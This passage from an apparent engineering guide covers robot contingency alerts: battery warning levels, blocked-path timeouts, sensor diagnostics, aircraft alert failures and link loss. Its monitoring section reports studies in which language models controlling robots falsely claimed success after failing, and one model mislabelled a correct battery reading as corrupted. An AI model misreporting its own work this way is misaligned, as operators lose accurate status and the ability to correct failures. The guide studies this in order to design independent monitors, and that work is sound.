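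The space catalogue uses FRET to write four requirements for what Astrobee, the space-station robot, must do when the signal is lost. None of them requires an alert, so the people on the ground have to learn of the loss from the missing signal.

One word also changes what the reconnection rule requires. In the main text of the catalogue, Astrobee has to reconnect whenever the ground signal *or* the connection to the station is missing. The appendix uses *and* instead. If the ground signal drops while Astrobee is still connected to the station, only the version in the main text requires it to reconnect. That version fits the original description, in which Astrobee shall attempt to reconnect after a loss of signal.

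Both versions require Astrobee to keep trying until the connections are back. In temporal logic, "until" can be strong (U), which requires the awaited event to happen eventually, or weak (W), which also allows for it never happening. The catalogue uses weak until because a robot in space may never regain its signal.

The inspection robot's repeated notices require the same choice between strong and weak until. Under strong until, a robot that keeps repeating its notice still breaks the rule if the operator never responds, whereas under weak until it complies even if it repeats the notice until its battery is flat. The experts who reviewed the catalogue saw a similar problem with reconnection, and advised that a robot should try to reconnect only for a limited time before doing something else, such as entering a safe mode. For the inspection robot, the specification could require it to end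 its patrol and drive to the charger after three notices without a response.

### Informing, asking and acting

People can mean different things by "alert". The Husky robot in the trial by Mitchell and colleagues had separate warning and fault thresholds, so it only informed the operator about a warming motor but stopped by itself for a low battery. If a warning persisted, the operator got the option to end the mission. Fault thresholds always took priority over warning thresholds.

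A specification should describe these three responses separately, because the operator's silence has a different effect in each. A warning requires no answer. If the operator ignores the option to end the mission, the mission continues. At the fault threshold, the robot stops regardless of what the operator does. This protects the robot only if the thresholds are sensible, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that an operator who sets them badly can put the mission ahead of the robot's health.

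Agrawal and colleagues also consider who may overrule the robot. Their drones first raise a low-battery alert on the operator's screen and later fly home. A human can forbid the return if the drone is doing something critical. In one scenario from discussions with the US Navy, a drone with floats finds a person in the sea, and no other drone or rescue boat is near. The system then switches off the automatic return, so that the drone lands on the water when its battery runs out and serves as a beacon. A human can switch the return back on. The low-battery notice in this case has to state that the drone will be lost if the operator does nothing.

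### When two contingencies occur together

Shankar and colleagues first wrote the rules for each contingency separately, then found problems when they considered them together. In the original plan, a drone with a moderately low battery would fly home, and one with a critically low battery would land immediately. But the drone needs GPS to fly home, so the team added a rule that a drone with a moderately low battery and no GPS also lands immediately.

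The software's generated tests set the two thresholds at 50% and 20%. They give these results:

| Remaining charge | GPS working | GPS lost |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Continue the mission | Hover, then end the flight if GPS does not return |
| 20% to 50% | Fly home | Land immediately |
| Below 20% | Land immediately | Land immediately |

A drone with 40% charge is in the middle row. If it loses GPS on the way home, it lands wherever it is. The published battery rules have no three-second wait for this case, so a GPS dropout too short to make a healthy drone hover would make this one start to land.

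For other combinations, the team ranked the contingencies by priority: battery first, then GPS, then leaving the permitted area, then loss of the ground station's signal. The three ways of leaving the permitted area originally had equal rank. That would have let two correct versions of the software behave differently, so the team ranked those as well.

Because the plan puts link loss last, a drone that loses the ground station's signal flies to a preset point and waits there for contact only if nothing else is wrong. If its battery is also low, it follows the battery rules instead. A drone that lands because of a critically low battery is supposed to report its location to the ground station, but it can't do so while the link is down. The order is still reasonable, because a drone that runs out of power in the air can injure somebody, but the operator should know beforehand that the report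 may never arrive.

A drone's actions need a strict order because it can carry out only one flight manoeuvre at a time, but notices can be combined. Suppose the inspection robot has 100 Wh left and needs up to 50 Wh to reach the charger, but a pallet blocks the only way back. The low-battery rule produces a notice that the robot is returning to the charger, and the blocked-path rule produces another that it is waiting for a clear path. Both rules are satisfied, but an operator who is used to blocked paths may see no reason to hurry.

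However, the robot has only 50 Wh to spare. If it still draws 100 W while it waits, it will no longer have enough charge for the trip after 30 minutes. The specification therefore needs a further rule for the moment when both alerts are active:

G(both → F[0,10 s] combined)

The combined notice should tell the operator that the path to the charger is blocked and that somebody has to clear it within 30 minutes or fetch the robot. The robot also needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers, such as moving to a safe parking place while it still has enough charge to get there.

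## Low battery and blocked path: choosing when to raise the alert

A battery runs down over hours, and many obstacles in a corridor move away within a minute. Neither problem has an obvious starting moment, so the designer has to choose when the robot alerts the operator. An alert that comes too late leaves the operator few options, but one that comes too early interrupts them about a problem that may go away without their help. People who receive many needless alerts also become less likely to act on the next one.

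The designer needs to know how accurate the battery gauge is before replacing the inspection robot's assumed 100 Wh threshold with a calculated one.

### How a robot estimates its charge

State of charge is the charge left in a battery as a percentage of its full capacity. No sensor measures it directly, so software estimates it from the battery's voltage, its current or both.

A battery's voltage falls as it empties, which lets software look up the charge that corresponds to each voltage. This works best when the battery is at rest. When current flows, the battery's internal resistance lowers the voltage at its terminals, an effect known as voltage sag:

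terminal voltage = resting voltage − current × internal resistance

Suppose the inspection robot has a 25 V battery with an internal resistance of 0.1 ohms. At its average draw of 100 W, the current is about 4 A and the voltage sags by 0.4 V. On a steep ramp the robot might draw 400 W, or about 16 A, and the voltage would sag by 1.6 V. A gauge that doesn't correct for sag would show a sudden loss of charge on the ramp and a recovery at the top. Many lithium batteries also hold nearly the same voltage for most of their discharge, so a small error in voltage can cause a large error in the estimated charge.

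The other method, coulomb counting, adds up the current leaving the battery and subtracts the total from a known starting charge. Voltage sag doesn't affect the count, but small errors accumulate. A current sensor that reads 0.1 A too low misses 0.5 Ah over a five-hour patrol, which is about 12.5 Wh at 25 V. Many gauges therefore count current while the robot works and use the voltage to correct the total when it rests.

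Cold makes both methods inaccurate. It raises the battery's internal resistance, so the voltage sags further and can fall low enough for the protective circuit to disconnect the battery while charge remains. A coulomb counter still shows that charge, but the robot can't use it until the battery warms up.

Ageing also raises the battery's resistance and permanently reduces its capacity. Suppose the robot's battery has lost a fifth of its capacity and now holds 400 Wh, but the software is still set to 500 Wh. After the robot has used 350 Wh, the gauge shows 150 Wh remaining when the battery has only 50 Wh. This 100 Wh error matters most near the end of the patrol, when the robot has to get home.

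### Working out the warning level

The warning level has to cover everything the robot may need energy for after the alert, plus the error in the gauge:

warning level = return energy + energy used while awaiting a response + detour margin + reserve + estimation error

Earlier examples allowed up to 50 Wh for the drive back. Suppose the plant has since added a distant tank yard to the patrol, and the drive back from there takes 45 minutes.

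| Part of the warning level | Energy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 75 Wh | 45 minutes at 100 W |
| Awaiting a response | 10 Wh | 6 minutes at 100 W |
| Detour | 15 Wh | 9 minutes of extra driving |
| Reserve | 25 Wh | 5% of a full battery |
| Estimation error | 25 Wh | The gauge may read 5% of a full battery too high |
| Total | 150 Wh | 30% of 500 Wh |

The six minutes give the operator time to decide, for example, whether to let the robot finish reading a gas sensor. If the operator doesn't answer, the robot starts back when 140 Wh remain. A robot that always heads home as soon as it raises the alert doesn't need this allowance.

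The reserve is for problems that the other figures don't cover. It also lets the robot keep reporting its position if it has to stop short of the charger. With the motors off, the computer and radio might draw 10 W, so 25 Wh would last two and a half hours.

A fixed 15% threshold would leave 75 Wh, which is enough for the return only if the trip is undisturbed and the gauge is exact. If the gauge read 25 Wh too high, the robot would have only 50 Wh and would stop after 30 of the 45 minutes. Even the 30% level does not protect against the aged battery described above, whose gauge was wrong by 100 Wh. The 25 Wh allowance is valid only if someone periodically measures the battery's capacity and updates the software.

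Adding the allowances assumes that everything goes wrong on the same trip. An engineer could instead treat the detour and the gauge error as independent and combine them as √(15² + 25²) ≈ 29 Wh, which is 11 Wh less than their sum. The smaller allowance is risky in winter, because snow can force a detour on the same day that cold reduces the usable charge.

The return energy also depends on where the robot is. Beside the charger it might be 5 Wh, which lowers the warning level to 80 Wh. A fixed level of 150 Wh would then trigger the alert 42 minutes earlier than necessary. Recalculating the level during the patrol avoids this. But if the software checks for events only between actions, as in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, then before each drive it has to calculate the return energy from where that drive will end.

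### How PX4 and ArduPilot handle a low battery

PX4 and ArduPilot are open-source autopilots, programs that control drones and other vehicles. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes three battery levels, which the user sets as percentages. PX4 issues a warning at the first level, whatever action the user has chosen for the other two. With the recommended setting, a drone flies home at the second level and lands where it is at the third.

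The recommended setting also includes a "distance-aware return", which works much like the warning-level formula but uses time. PX4 estimates how long the flight home would take, including the climb, descent and landing, and adds a safety margin. When the battery's remaining flight time drops to that total, the drone turns back. It keeps heading home even if the estimate improves on the way, so a fluctuating estimate can't make it turn around repeatedly.

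Without an estimate of the remaining flight time, the distance-aware return never triggers, and PX4 doesn't warn the operator. The estimate can be missing because the user hasn't entered the battery's capacity, which PX4 needs when it measures the battery itself and which is unset by default. The drone then relies only on the fixed battery levels, which don't account for distance.

PX4 can also limit total flight time. It issues a warning at 90% of the limit and sends the drone home at 100%. This function is off by default and is meant for complying with regulations that cap mission length, but a timer can also guard against a faulty battery gauge. The inspection robot should be down to 150 Wh after about three and a half hours at its average draw, so an alert set for that time would go off even if the gauge had stuck at 300 Wh.

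ArduPilot uses a timer to deal with voltage sag. According to ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe*, a drone's low-battery response starts when the voltage has been below a threshold, 10.5 V by default, for more than ten seconds. The user can also set a minimum remaining capacity, for which ArduPilot suggests 20% of a full battery, and can choose a voltage reading that corrects for sag. With the timer, a robot that draws power in bursts might not trigger the response until the battery is nearly empty.

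When the response starts, a buzzer sounds, lights flash yellow and "Low Battery!" appears at the ground station if the data link is connected. The user can also choose an automatic action, such as returning or landing. A pilot can cancel this action by changing the flight mode, but the same response won't trigger again until the autopilot restarts. If a pilot cancels the return to finish a task and then loses track of time, they are protected only if someone has set a second, lower threshold.

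The defaults for wheeled vehicles are less protective. In ArduPilot's *Failsafes*, both battery thresholds are zero by default, which disables them, and the default action is to do nothing. A new ground robot therefore raises no low-battery alarm through this function until someone configures it. By default, ArduPilot also ignores these failsafes when the vehicle is in Hold mode, which keeps it stationary. A robot waiting in Hold mode behind an obstacle could drain its battery without triggering the low-battery response.

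Some companies set battery alert levels for their customers. DeltaQuad's *Low Battery Failsafe Trigger* gives a default warning level of 15% for the company's drones and recommends leaving the settings unchanged. The drone in a DroneUp manual alerts its pilot at 30% and starts its return at the same time, so it doesn't need to reserve energy for waiting on a response. At 11%, it lands where it is. These percentages don't show which company is more cautious, because the energy needed to return depends on the aircraft and the distance.

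### How a robot infers that its path is blocked

A robot can infer that its path is blocked when its software finds no route to the goal, or when it finds a route but the robot makes no progress along it. Nav2, an open-source navigation system that runs on the widely used robot software framework ROS 2, uses both signs.

Nav2 plans routes on a costmap, a grid that records which areas are free, occupied or best avoided. Its *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough* explains that the default setup plans a new route about once a second. If a pallet blocks one corridor but another is open, the robot takes the detour and has no blockage to report, though it may need to recalculate its battery warning level. If every route is blocked, planning fails.

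The second sign needs a definition of progress. By default, Nav2's *PoseProgressChecker* requires the robot to move 0.5 m or turn 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, within ten seconds. Its source code compares the robot's position and heading with stored earlier values and restarts the timer whenever the difference is large enough, without checking whether the robot is closer to its goal. A robot that moves 0.6 m back and forth in front of a pallet can therefore keep passing the test. Nav2 also has a simpler version that ignores turns, but it too accepts movement in any direction.

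Both signs can be wrong if an obstacle sensor is faulty. For example, dirt on the laser scanner can look like a wall, so the robot reports a blocked path in an empty corridor.

### How retries delay or suppress the alert

A robot shouldn't call the operator at the first failed plan, because it can often solve the problem by itself. Nav2's first remedy is to clear the costmap, in case the obstacle has gone but is still on the map, and try again. If that fails, it works through four recovery actions:

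1. Clear both costmaps, the one for the whole area and the one for the robot's immediate surroundings.
2. Turn by 90 degrees.
3. Wait for five seconds.
4. Reverse by 0.3 m.

After each successful action, the robot tries to reach its goal again. By default, it can retry six times, for up to seven attempts in all. Nav2's *Navigate To Pose With Consistent Replanning And If Path Becomes Invalid* explains that a related setup retries six times because crowds and temporary sensor faults may pass.

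The time taken by six retries depends on why the robot is blocked. If every route is closed on the map, each attempt fails almost at once, and the whole sequence might last 10 to 15 seconds, most of it spent waiting, turning and reversing. If the map shows a free route but the robot can't move along it, each attempt lasts at least the ten seconds of the progress test, so the first attempt and six retries take more than a minute. An engineer who needs an alert within 60 seconds can't get it by choosing a number of retries.

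Nav2's default sequence doesn't alert a human either. When the retries run out, Nav2 returns a failure to the program that requested the drive, and the developer of that program has to add the alert. If the program just requests the same drive again, the retries start over, and the robot can stay in front of the pallet all night without anyone being notified.

Other settings can also delay the failure. Nav2 lets the user set how long the controller, which steers the robot along its route, may keep failing before the attempt ends. A value of −1 removes the limit, so the progress test has to catch the blockage instead. A timeout around the retries does not always help. In some robot software, nothing else in the program can interrupt a retry loop until it has run all its attempts, so if the loop is endless, the timeout never takes effect.

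A more reliable design puts the alert timer in a separate program. Under ROS's *NavigateToPose*, the navigation software provides feedback during a drive, including the elapsed time, the number of recoveries and the distance remaining. The separate program can start its timer when the robot stops getting closer to its goal. The timer should keep running through retries, turns on the spot and short reverses, but reset when the robot gets a new route, since a detour may increase the remaining distance while the robot is driving normally.

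### Choosing the timeout

The timeout decides how long a blockage may last before the robot alerts the operator. Suppose the inspection robot meets 100 blockages in a month. Ten never clear without help. The other 90 clear by themselves after an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 20 seconds, which means that each has the same chance of clearing in the next second however long it has already lasted. The number of needless alerts for a timeout of T seconds is then:

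needless alerts = 90 × e^(−T/20)

| Timeout | Needless alerts | Alerts that need a human | Share of alerts that need a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | About 43 | 10 | 19% |
| 30 s | About 20 | 10 | 33% |
| 60 s | 4 or 5 | 10 | 69% |
| 90 s | 1 | 10 | 91% |

With a 30-second timeout, two out of three alerts are needless. A 60-second timeout avoids about 16 needless alerts, but the operator learns of each of the ten real blockages 30 seconds later. The extra delay totals 300 seconds, or about 19 seconds for each needless alert avoided.

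Whether this is a good exchange depends on what an interruption costs. If one needless alert is as bad as r seconds of delay to a real one, the total cost in seconds is:

cost = 90 × e^(−T/20) × r + 10 × T

The best timeout, in seconds, is T = 20 × ln(0.45 × r), where a needless alert is as bad as r seconds of delay. If r is 10, the best timeout is about 30 seconds, and if r is 45, it is about 60 seconds. Even if r is 450, it is only about 106 seconds, because almost every blockage that was going to clear has cleared by then.

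Real blockages may not follow this pattern. A lorry that takes ten minutes to unload would trigger an alert under any of these timeouts, even though it leaves without anyone's help. The plant can record how long blockages last during the first few weeks and replace the assumed figures with its own. In the meantime, the operator's screen can show "waiting for a clear path" from the first second as a silent status message.

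The robot can also ask people nearby for help before alerting the control room. The richer signalling scheme in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* includes a spoken request to clear the obstacle. The researchers showed the robot's messages to 100 people in an online survey and 139 visitors at a Munich museum. Across all the messages, people understood speech combined with gestures better than lights alone, but understanding was noticeably worse in the museum than online. The study tested only whether people understood the robot, so we don't know how many would have moved the obstacle. Such a request takes little effort to try during the timeout, as long as it doesn't delay the alert to the operator.

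### Places where the robot should not wait

A 60-second timeout is reasonable only where a robot can stand still for a minute without endangering anyone. On 15 January 2026, a passenger train in Miami hit a delivery robot that had stopped on a railway crossing. Guillermo Dapelo, who filmed the collision, said the robot had been there for about 15 minutes (FOX Business, *SEE IT*, 2026). Coco Robotics, which owned the robot, said the robot had a rare hardware failure while crossing. The company also said human "safety pilots" monitor its robots in real time.

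It is unclear what those safety pilots knew. In FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026), Dapelo says that an Uber Eats delivery driver had called the company to report where the robot was, and that the train came within minutes. In its comments to FOX Business, the company did not say whether the robot had also sent an alert or whether a safety pilot had already noticed the problem.

Reports also conflict on the place and date. *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks* (Knese, 2026) puts the collision in Fort Lauderdale on a Friday. The other reports put it in Miami on Thursday evening, and a letter from the Florida congressman Jimmy Patronis (2026) to the National Transportation Safety Board gives the same city and date. Patronis wrote that there were no reported injuries and asked whether the board was investigating. The railway magazine *Trains* asked the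 board the same question, according to *Congressman wants answers on train-vs.-delivery-robot incident* (Lassen, 2026). An investigation could establish when the company first learned that its robot was on the tracks.

If Dapelo's estimate is right and the robot's computer and radio still worked, an alert after 60 seconds would have left about 14 minutes to respond, and an immediate alert about 15. But another robot might break down with less time before the next train. If the hardware failure had disabled the computer or radio, no timeout on the robot would have helped, and the control centre would have had to notice that the robot's messages had stopped.

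The inspection robot's map should therefore mark places where the timeout is zero, such as railway crossings, roads and emergency exits. If two of the 100 monthly blockages happen in these places, alerting immediately adds at most two needless alerts a month. The robot should also try to leave these places at once, without going through its usual turns and waits.

The alert has to include the robot's location and why it is dangerous. At a railway crossing, it should also include the railway's emergency number, because an operator who can't move the robot may still be able to get the trains stopped.

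It is better still for the robot not to stop on a crossing at all. The US Department of Transportation (2026) lists "Do Not Stop on Tracks" signs among recent improvements along the railway line from Miami to Cocoa. A robot can follow the same rule by entering a crossing only when it has free space on the far side and enough charge to get across. This would prevent most stops caused by a blocked path or a low battery, but not a breakdown halfway across, so the crossing still needs a timeout of zero.

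## Sensor failure, and failures the system cannot see

A timeout of zero at a railway crossing helps only if the robot's software can detect the problem. If the laser scanner's cable comes loose, the data stops and the software can report the failure within a second. A film of oil on the scanner's window can cause a silent failure, because the scanner may keep sending distances that look normal but are wrong. Such failures make the sensor-failure alert the hardest of the four to guarantee.

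### How software checks a sensor

The simplest check is for missing data. If the inspection robot's scanner normally sends ten scans a second, the software can raise an alert after half a second without one. This catches broken cables, dead power supplies and crashes in the driver, the program that reads the sensor. It misses a driver that keeps resending the last scan with a new timestamp.

Range and rate checks test whether a value, or its change over time, is physically possible. A gauge can't correctly read 600 Wh on a 500 Wh battery, and a robot with a top speed of 2.5 m/s can't move 10 m in a second. But wrong values often stay within these limits. A gauge stuck at 300 Wh passes both checks. So does a position estimate that drifts by 1 cm a second, although it is off by 6 m after ten minutes.

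Software can also compare a sensor's reading with a model's prediction, which is based on other information. At a draw of 100 W, the battery should lose 25 Wh in 15 minutes. If the software allows a difference of 25 Wh, it will catch the stuck gauge after about 15 minutes. Slow drift is harder to catch because many navigation programs use the measured position to correct the predicted one. The prediction then drifts along with the faulty sensor, and the difference between them stays small. The model can also be wrong. If the wheels slip on a wet floor, the robot moves less than the model predicts, and the software may report a fault in a healthy scanner.

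The remaining method is to install several sensors that measure the same thing. If two sensors disagree, the software can detect that one is wrong, but not which one. With three, it can use the readings from the two that agree. This method fails when the same cause affects several sensors, for example when a cloud of steam is in front of two scanners.

### Diagnostic coverage

Diagnostic coverage is the share of failures that automatic checks detect. Safety standards usually count only dangerous failures. ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine control systems, rates coverage as low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%.

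The table shows how coverage might build up over 100 scanner failures. The numbers are assumptions.

| Check | Extra failures caught | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | 55 | 55% |
| Range and rate | 20 | 75% |
| Comparison with wheel movement | 13 | 88% |
| Comparison with a second scanner | 9 | 97% |

The last three failures affect both scanners in the same way. For those, the notification chain ends before its first step is complete.

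Coverage strongly affects how long the robot works with a bad scanner. Suppose a technician fixes a reported failure within two hours, while an unreported one lasts until the next manual inspection. If inspections happen every 30 days, an unreported failure lasts 15 days on average, or 360 hours. At 75% coverage, the average failure lasts 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 360 ≈ 92 hours. At 97%, it lasts about 13 hours, and nearly 11 of those come from the 3% of failures that the checks miss. Faster repairs would barely change this figure, but weekly inspections would reduce it to about 4.5 hours.

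A coverage figure depends on which failures the test includes. An engineer who tests the checks by unplugging the scanner 100 times will measure 100% coverage even if only the missing-data check works.

### How two wrong sensors can outvote a correct one

Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, studied sensor comparison in urban air mobility (short passenger flights within a city). They built a software copilot for a simulated aircraft that gets its position from GPS, lidar and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which tracks the aircraft's own movement. Tall buildings can disturb GPS, so the copilot has to detect when GPS is unreliable.

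Under the copilot's requirements, a sensor is reliable if the position it reports is within a permitted distance of the position reported by at least one other sensor. That distance depends on the aircraft's height above the ground. When the sensor in use fails this test, the copilot alerts the pilot, but it switches to another sensor only if the pilot agrees.

This table applies the rule with an assumed limit of 5 m. The aircraft's true position is 0 m, and the other values are invented readings along one line.

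| Situation | GPS | Lidar | IMU | Sensors judged reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings disturb GPS | 30 m | 1 m | 2 m | Lidar and IMU |
| Lidar and IMU share a fault | 0 m | 20 m | 22 m | Lidar and IMU |
| Readings spread out gradually | 0 m | 4 m | 8 m | All three |
| No two readings agree | 0 m | 20 m | 40 m | None |

The rule works in the first situation. In the second, GPS is correct, but the other two outvote it. This could happen if engineers use the lidar position to correct the IMU, which can't determine its starting point by itself. If the lidar software then mistakes one building for another, both positions become wrong by about the same amount, and the copilot would recommend that the pilot stop using the only correct sensor.

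The pilot can refuse a change of sensor. Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved in a formal model that the sensor in use stays the same if the pilot disagrees. But to disagree, a pilot needs independent evidence, such as a landmark outside the window. An operator in a remote control room may have only the readings that the software has already compared.

Requiring the pilot's agreement is also a problem when the copilot is right and the pilot doesn't answer, because the aircraft keeps using the faulty sensor. In the formal model, the pilot responds to every alert, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues left late and missing responses to future work.

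Their checks also found a mistake in the copilot software. Replacement sensors were required to be reliable, but the software did not check this before recommending one. It could therefore have asked the pilot to exchange one bad sensor for another.

### Two aircraft alerts that failed

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An alert labelled AOA DISAGREE was supposed to appear when their readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing intended the alert to be standard, but the display software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. Most airlines had not bought the indicator, so the alert did not work on most of the fleet.

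Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found that the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right. The automatic system that repeatedly pushed the nose down used only the left sensor. The committee listed the lack of a sensor disagreement alert as a contributing factor, partly because the same sensor had been wrong on the previous flight. If the alert had appeared then, that crew could have reported it and helped the mechanics find the fault. We can't tell whether an alert on the last flight would have saved the aircraft, since the crew would still have had to deal with the nose-down movements.

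The comparison between the sensors was sound, but its result never reached the pilots. This supports a rule that a safety alert must not depend on an optional feature, and that engineers must test the alert on every configuration sold. If the inspection robot's scanner alert appears only on a paid diagnostics screen, operators at a plant without that screen will not see it.

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The French investigation bureau BEA (2012) found that ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes and the autopilot disconnected. The crew then pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift.

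A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The software treated angle-of-attack data as invalid when measured airspeed was below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work. Without valid data, it switched the warning off. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the airspeed readings became valid again and the warning came back. The BEA recommended that regulators review how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds.

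The software's designers had good reason to reject unreliable data, which could have caused false warnings, but it was a mistake to treat "no valid data" as "no stall". An active alert should therefore continue until valid data show that the problem is over. If the inspection robot has reported a blocked path and steam then blinds its scanner, the screen should keep the alert and add that the robot can no longer check the path.

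### Robots that learn from examples

A neural network is a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. It produces an answer for almost any input. If a camera lens fogs up, a network that looks for people may report an empty corridor with a high confidence score. The camera is still sending images on time and the program hasn't crashed, so the usual checks detect no fault.

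Some robots use a learned policy, a network that turns camera images directly into movements. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents a monitor called Sentinel that can detect when a policy's intended actions conflict from one moment to the next, but a policy that is consistently wrong would pass this test.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor on recordings of successful and failed attempts at a task. One part of the monitor estimates from the current camera images whether the attempt is failing. Another predicts what the policy's next movements will lead to. The monitor raises an alarm if either estimate crosses a threshold set using further successful attempts.

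They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed attempts that trigger an alarm and the share of successful attempts that don't. A monitor that always raises an alarm scores 0.5, and so does one that never raises an alarm. The table gives the results on a real robot.

| Task | Attempts that succeeded | ReAP's balanced accuracy | Six other monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding cloth | 60% | 0.71 | 0.51 to 0.69 |
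| Stacking plates | 75% | 0.90 | 0.52 to 0.89 |
| Picking up cubes | 50% | 0.80 | 0.53 to 0.80 |

Two monitors that both score 0.80 can perform very differently. One might detect 80% of failures and raise false alarms on 20% of successful attempts, while the other detects 95% of failures and raises false alarms on 35% of successful attempts.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successful attempts. About three in four alarms are real if the robot fails in 25 of 100 attempts, but only about one in twelve if it fails in one of 100. A more reliable robot therefore needs a monitor with a much lower false alarm rate, or its operator will learn to ignore the alarms.

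Early alarms can also be less accurate. In one simulated test by Liu and colleagues, a monitor called Diff-DAgger raised its first alarm an average of 16% of the way through failed attempts, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.53. ReAP averaged 0.80 across four simulated settings, and its first alarm came an average of 41% of the way through. The timing averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the attempt.

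### Language models that report success after failing

In other robots, a language model chooses each action. Tests in 2026 found that these robots often don't report when they have failed, even though they can write their own status reports.

In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, control simulated robot arms in 30 tasks, such as inserting a graphics card. The model had to decide when it had finished, and the researchers checked the result separately. Claude ended 82.1% of its failed attempts by claiming the task was complete, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 70.9% of its own. Overall, 26.0% of Claude's completion claims and 21.8% of GPT-6 Astra's were false.

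In most of these cases, the cameras had recorded the failure. In a follow-up analysis of 23 tasks, the researchers gave only the final images to a fresh copy of a model, which had not carried out the task. It recognised 70.2% of Claude's false claims and 80.9% of GPT-6 Astra's. Both models had usually claimed success without looking again.

Checking individual actions helped only a little. When the software reported failed grasps and placements to Claude, the share of failed attempts that ended in a false claim fell from 87.5% to 81.2%. A robot can carry out each step correctly and still put the parts in the wrong places.

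*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that some models reported success without making any progress. It suggests that they may have misjudged the situation, or may have reported success simply to end the task.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test from Andon Labs, is less direct evidence. It put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot that delivered butter in an office. None of its six tasks tested whether a robot reports its own failure. In the closest one, the robot had to notice that the person it was looking for had moved. All six models failed every time, while the human operators always succeeded. The models also waited for confirmation that somebody had taken the butter in only 10% of trials, compared with 67% for the humans. Each model had only five trials per task, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

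An incident during development, in which the battery was running low and the charging dock had malfunctioned, is closer to the inspection robot's problem. At first, the model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, accurately reported 19% charge and a failed docking attempt, and recommended that a person help. After about twenty more attempts, it was writing pages of jokes and invented errors, and labelled the correct battery reading as "memory_corruption". Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce this with newer models. Still, a low-battery alert should come from a simple program with fixed wording, so that errors in the planner's output can't obscure it.

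### What happens when a planner receives a wrong value

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how language models respond when a tool returns an explicit error or a believable wrong value. The experiment used software tasks such as booking travel, not robots, but the faults resemble those of sensors.

The six models treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of comparable trials without a fault, so some of those detections may have been due to chance. In a smaller test on two versions of one model, an instruction to check every result made no clear difference.

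This is a good reason to run the range, rate and model checks before the data reach the planner. The planner then receives "battery gauge has failed" instead of a believable reading of 300 Wh. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* recommends similar feedback for failed actions. Its software turns log entries into short explanations, such as "unreachable pose", because without these explanations a language model may generate a plausible but wrong cause. An operator given the wrong cause might send a mechanic to repair the wrong part.

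### The case for a separate monitor

A separate monitor is a program that judges the robot's behaviour without relying on the learned component's own report. Results from Bai and colleagues support this approach, since a fresh model detected many failures that the acting model had reported as successes. If their figures for Claude carried over to another robot, 82.1% of failures would end in a false claim of success and the monitor would miss 29.8% of those, so about 24% of all failures would still look like successes. That is a large improvement, but the estimate doesn't account for false alarms on successful attempts.

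The monitor should examine the state of the world, not the planner's description of it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that language models used as judges were misled when an agent ended with a confident message. The inspection robot's monitor could check that the robot reached each gas sensor and stored a new reading, whatever the planner wrote in its summary.

A monitor can also be much simpler than the program it watches. The hypothetical nuclear inspection robot in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* has a small controller with two radiation limits. It slows the robot above the lower limit and triggers the emergency stop above the higher one. Engineers can check every possible state of such a controller, which they can't do for a large neural network. But if the radiation sensor reads too low, the controller lets the robot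 carry on. The paper also proposes monitors that check assumptions about sensor data while the robot is working, but it does not test these monitors.

The main objection to separate monitors is that separate software doesn't help if both programs depend on the same faulty sensor. The monitor needs at least one source of information that the learned component doesn't use. For the inspection robot, this could be a contact bumper or a count of wheel turns. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) describes a way to test whether a sensor is suitable by causing failures on purpose and training a small program to identify each cause from that sensor's data alone. If the program succeeds, the data contain the information needed to identify the cause, but failure doesn't prove the information is missing, because a better program might still find it.

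Learned monitors also need examples of failure. Liu and colleagues collected failed attempts for each real task, which is quick when a robot drops half its cubes but slow when it rarely fails. A plant could start with fixed checks and add a learned monitor once it has enough recordings.

With these changes, the sensor-failure rule for the inspection robot could read:

> When a sensor fails any of the listed checks, the monitor shall notify the operator within ten seconds. The notice shall name the sensor, the failed check and the functions that can no longer be trusted. The monitor shall send it without using the planner. No alert shall clear until valid data show that the problem has ended.

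The rule no longer covers every sensor failure, so the specification should also list the known failures that no check detects, such as oil on both scanners, and state how often a person must inspect for them.

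## Detecting and announcing a degraded or lost link

A robot can't report a lost link over that same link, so the operator's station has to raise the alert when the robot's messages stop. The designer has to decide how long the silence must last before it does so, and make sure the alert reaches a screen.

### What goes wrong with a link

A link can lose messages, deliver them late, carry too little data, or work in only one direction. Each problem needs its own measurement:

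- **Loss:** The robot numbers its messages. If the station receives 41, 42 and 44, then 43 is missing or late.
- **Delay:** The robot sends a message, the station replies at once, and the robot times the round trip. Only the robot's clock is involved, so the two clocks don't have to agree.
- **Bandwidth:** The robot compares the data it has to send each second with the data the link accepts.
- **Direction:** Each end tells the other which messages it has received.

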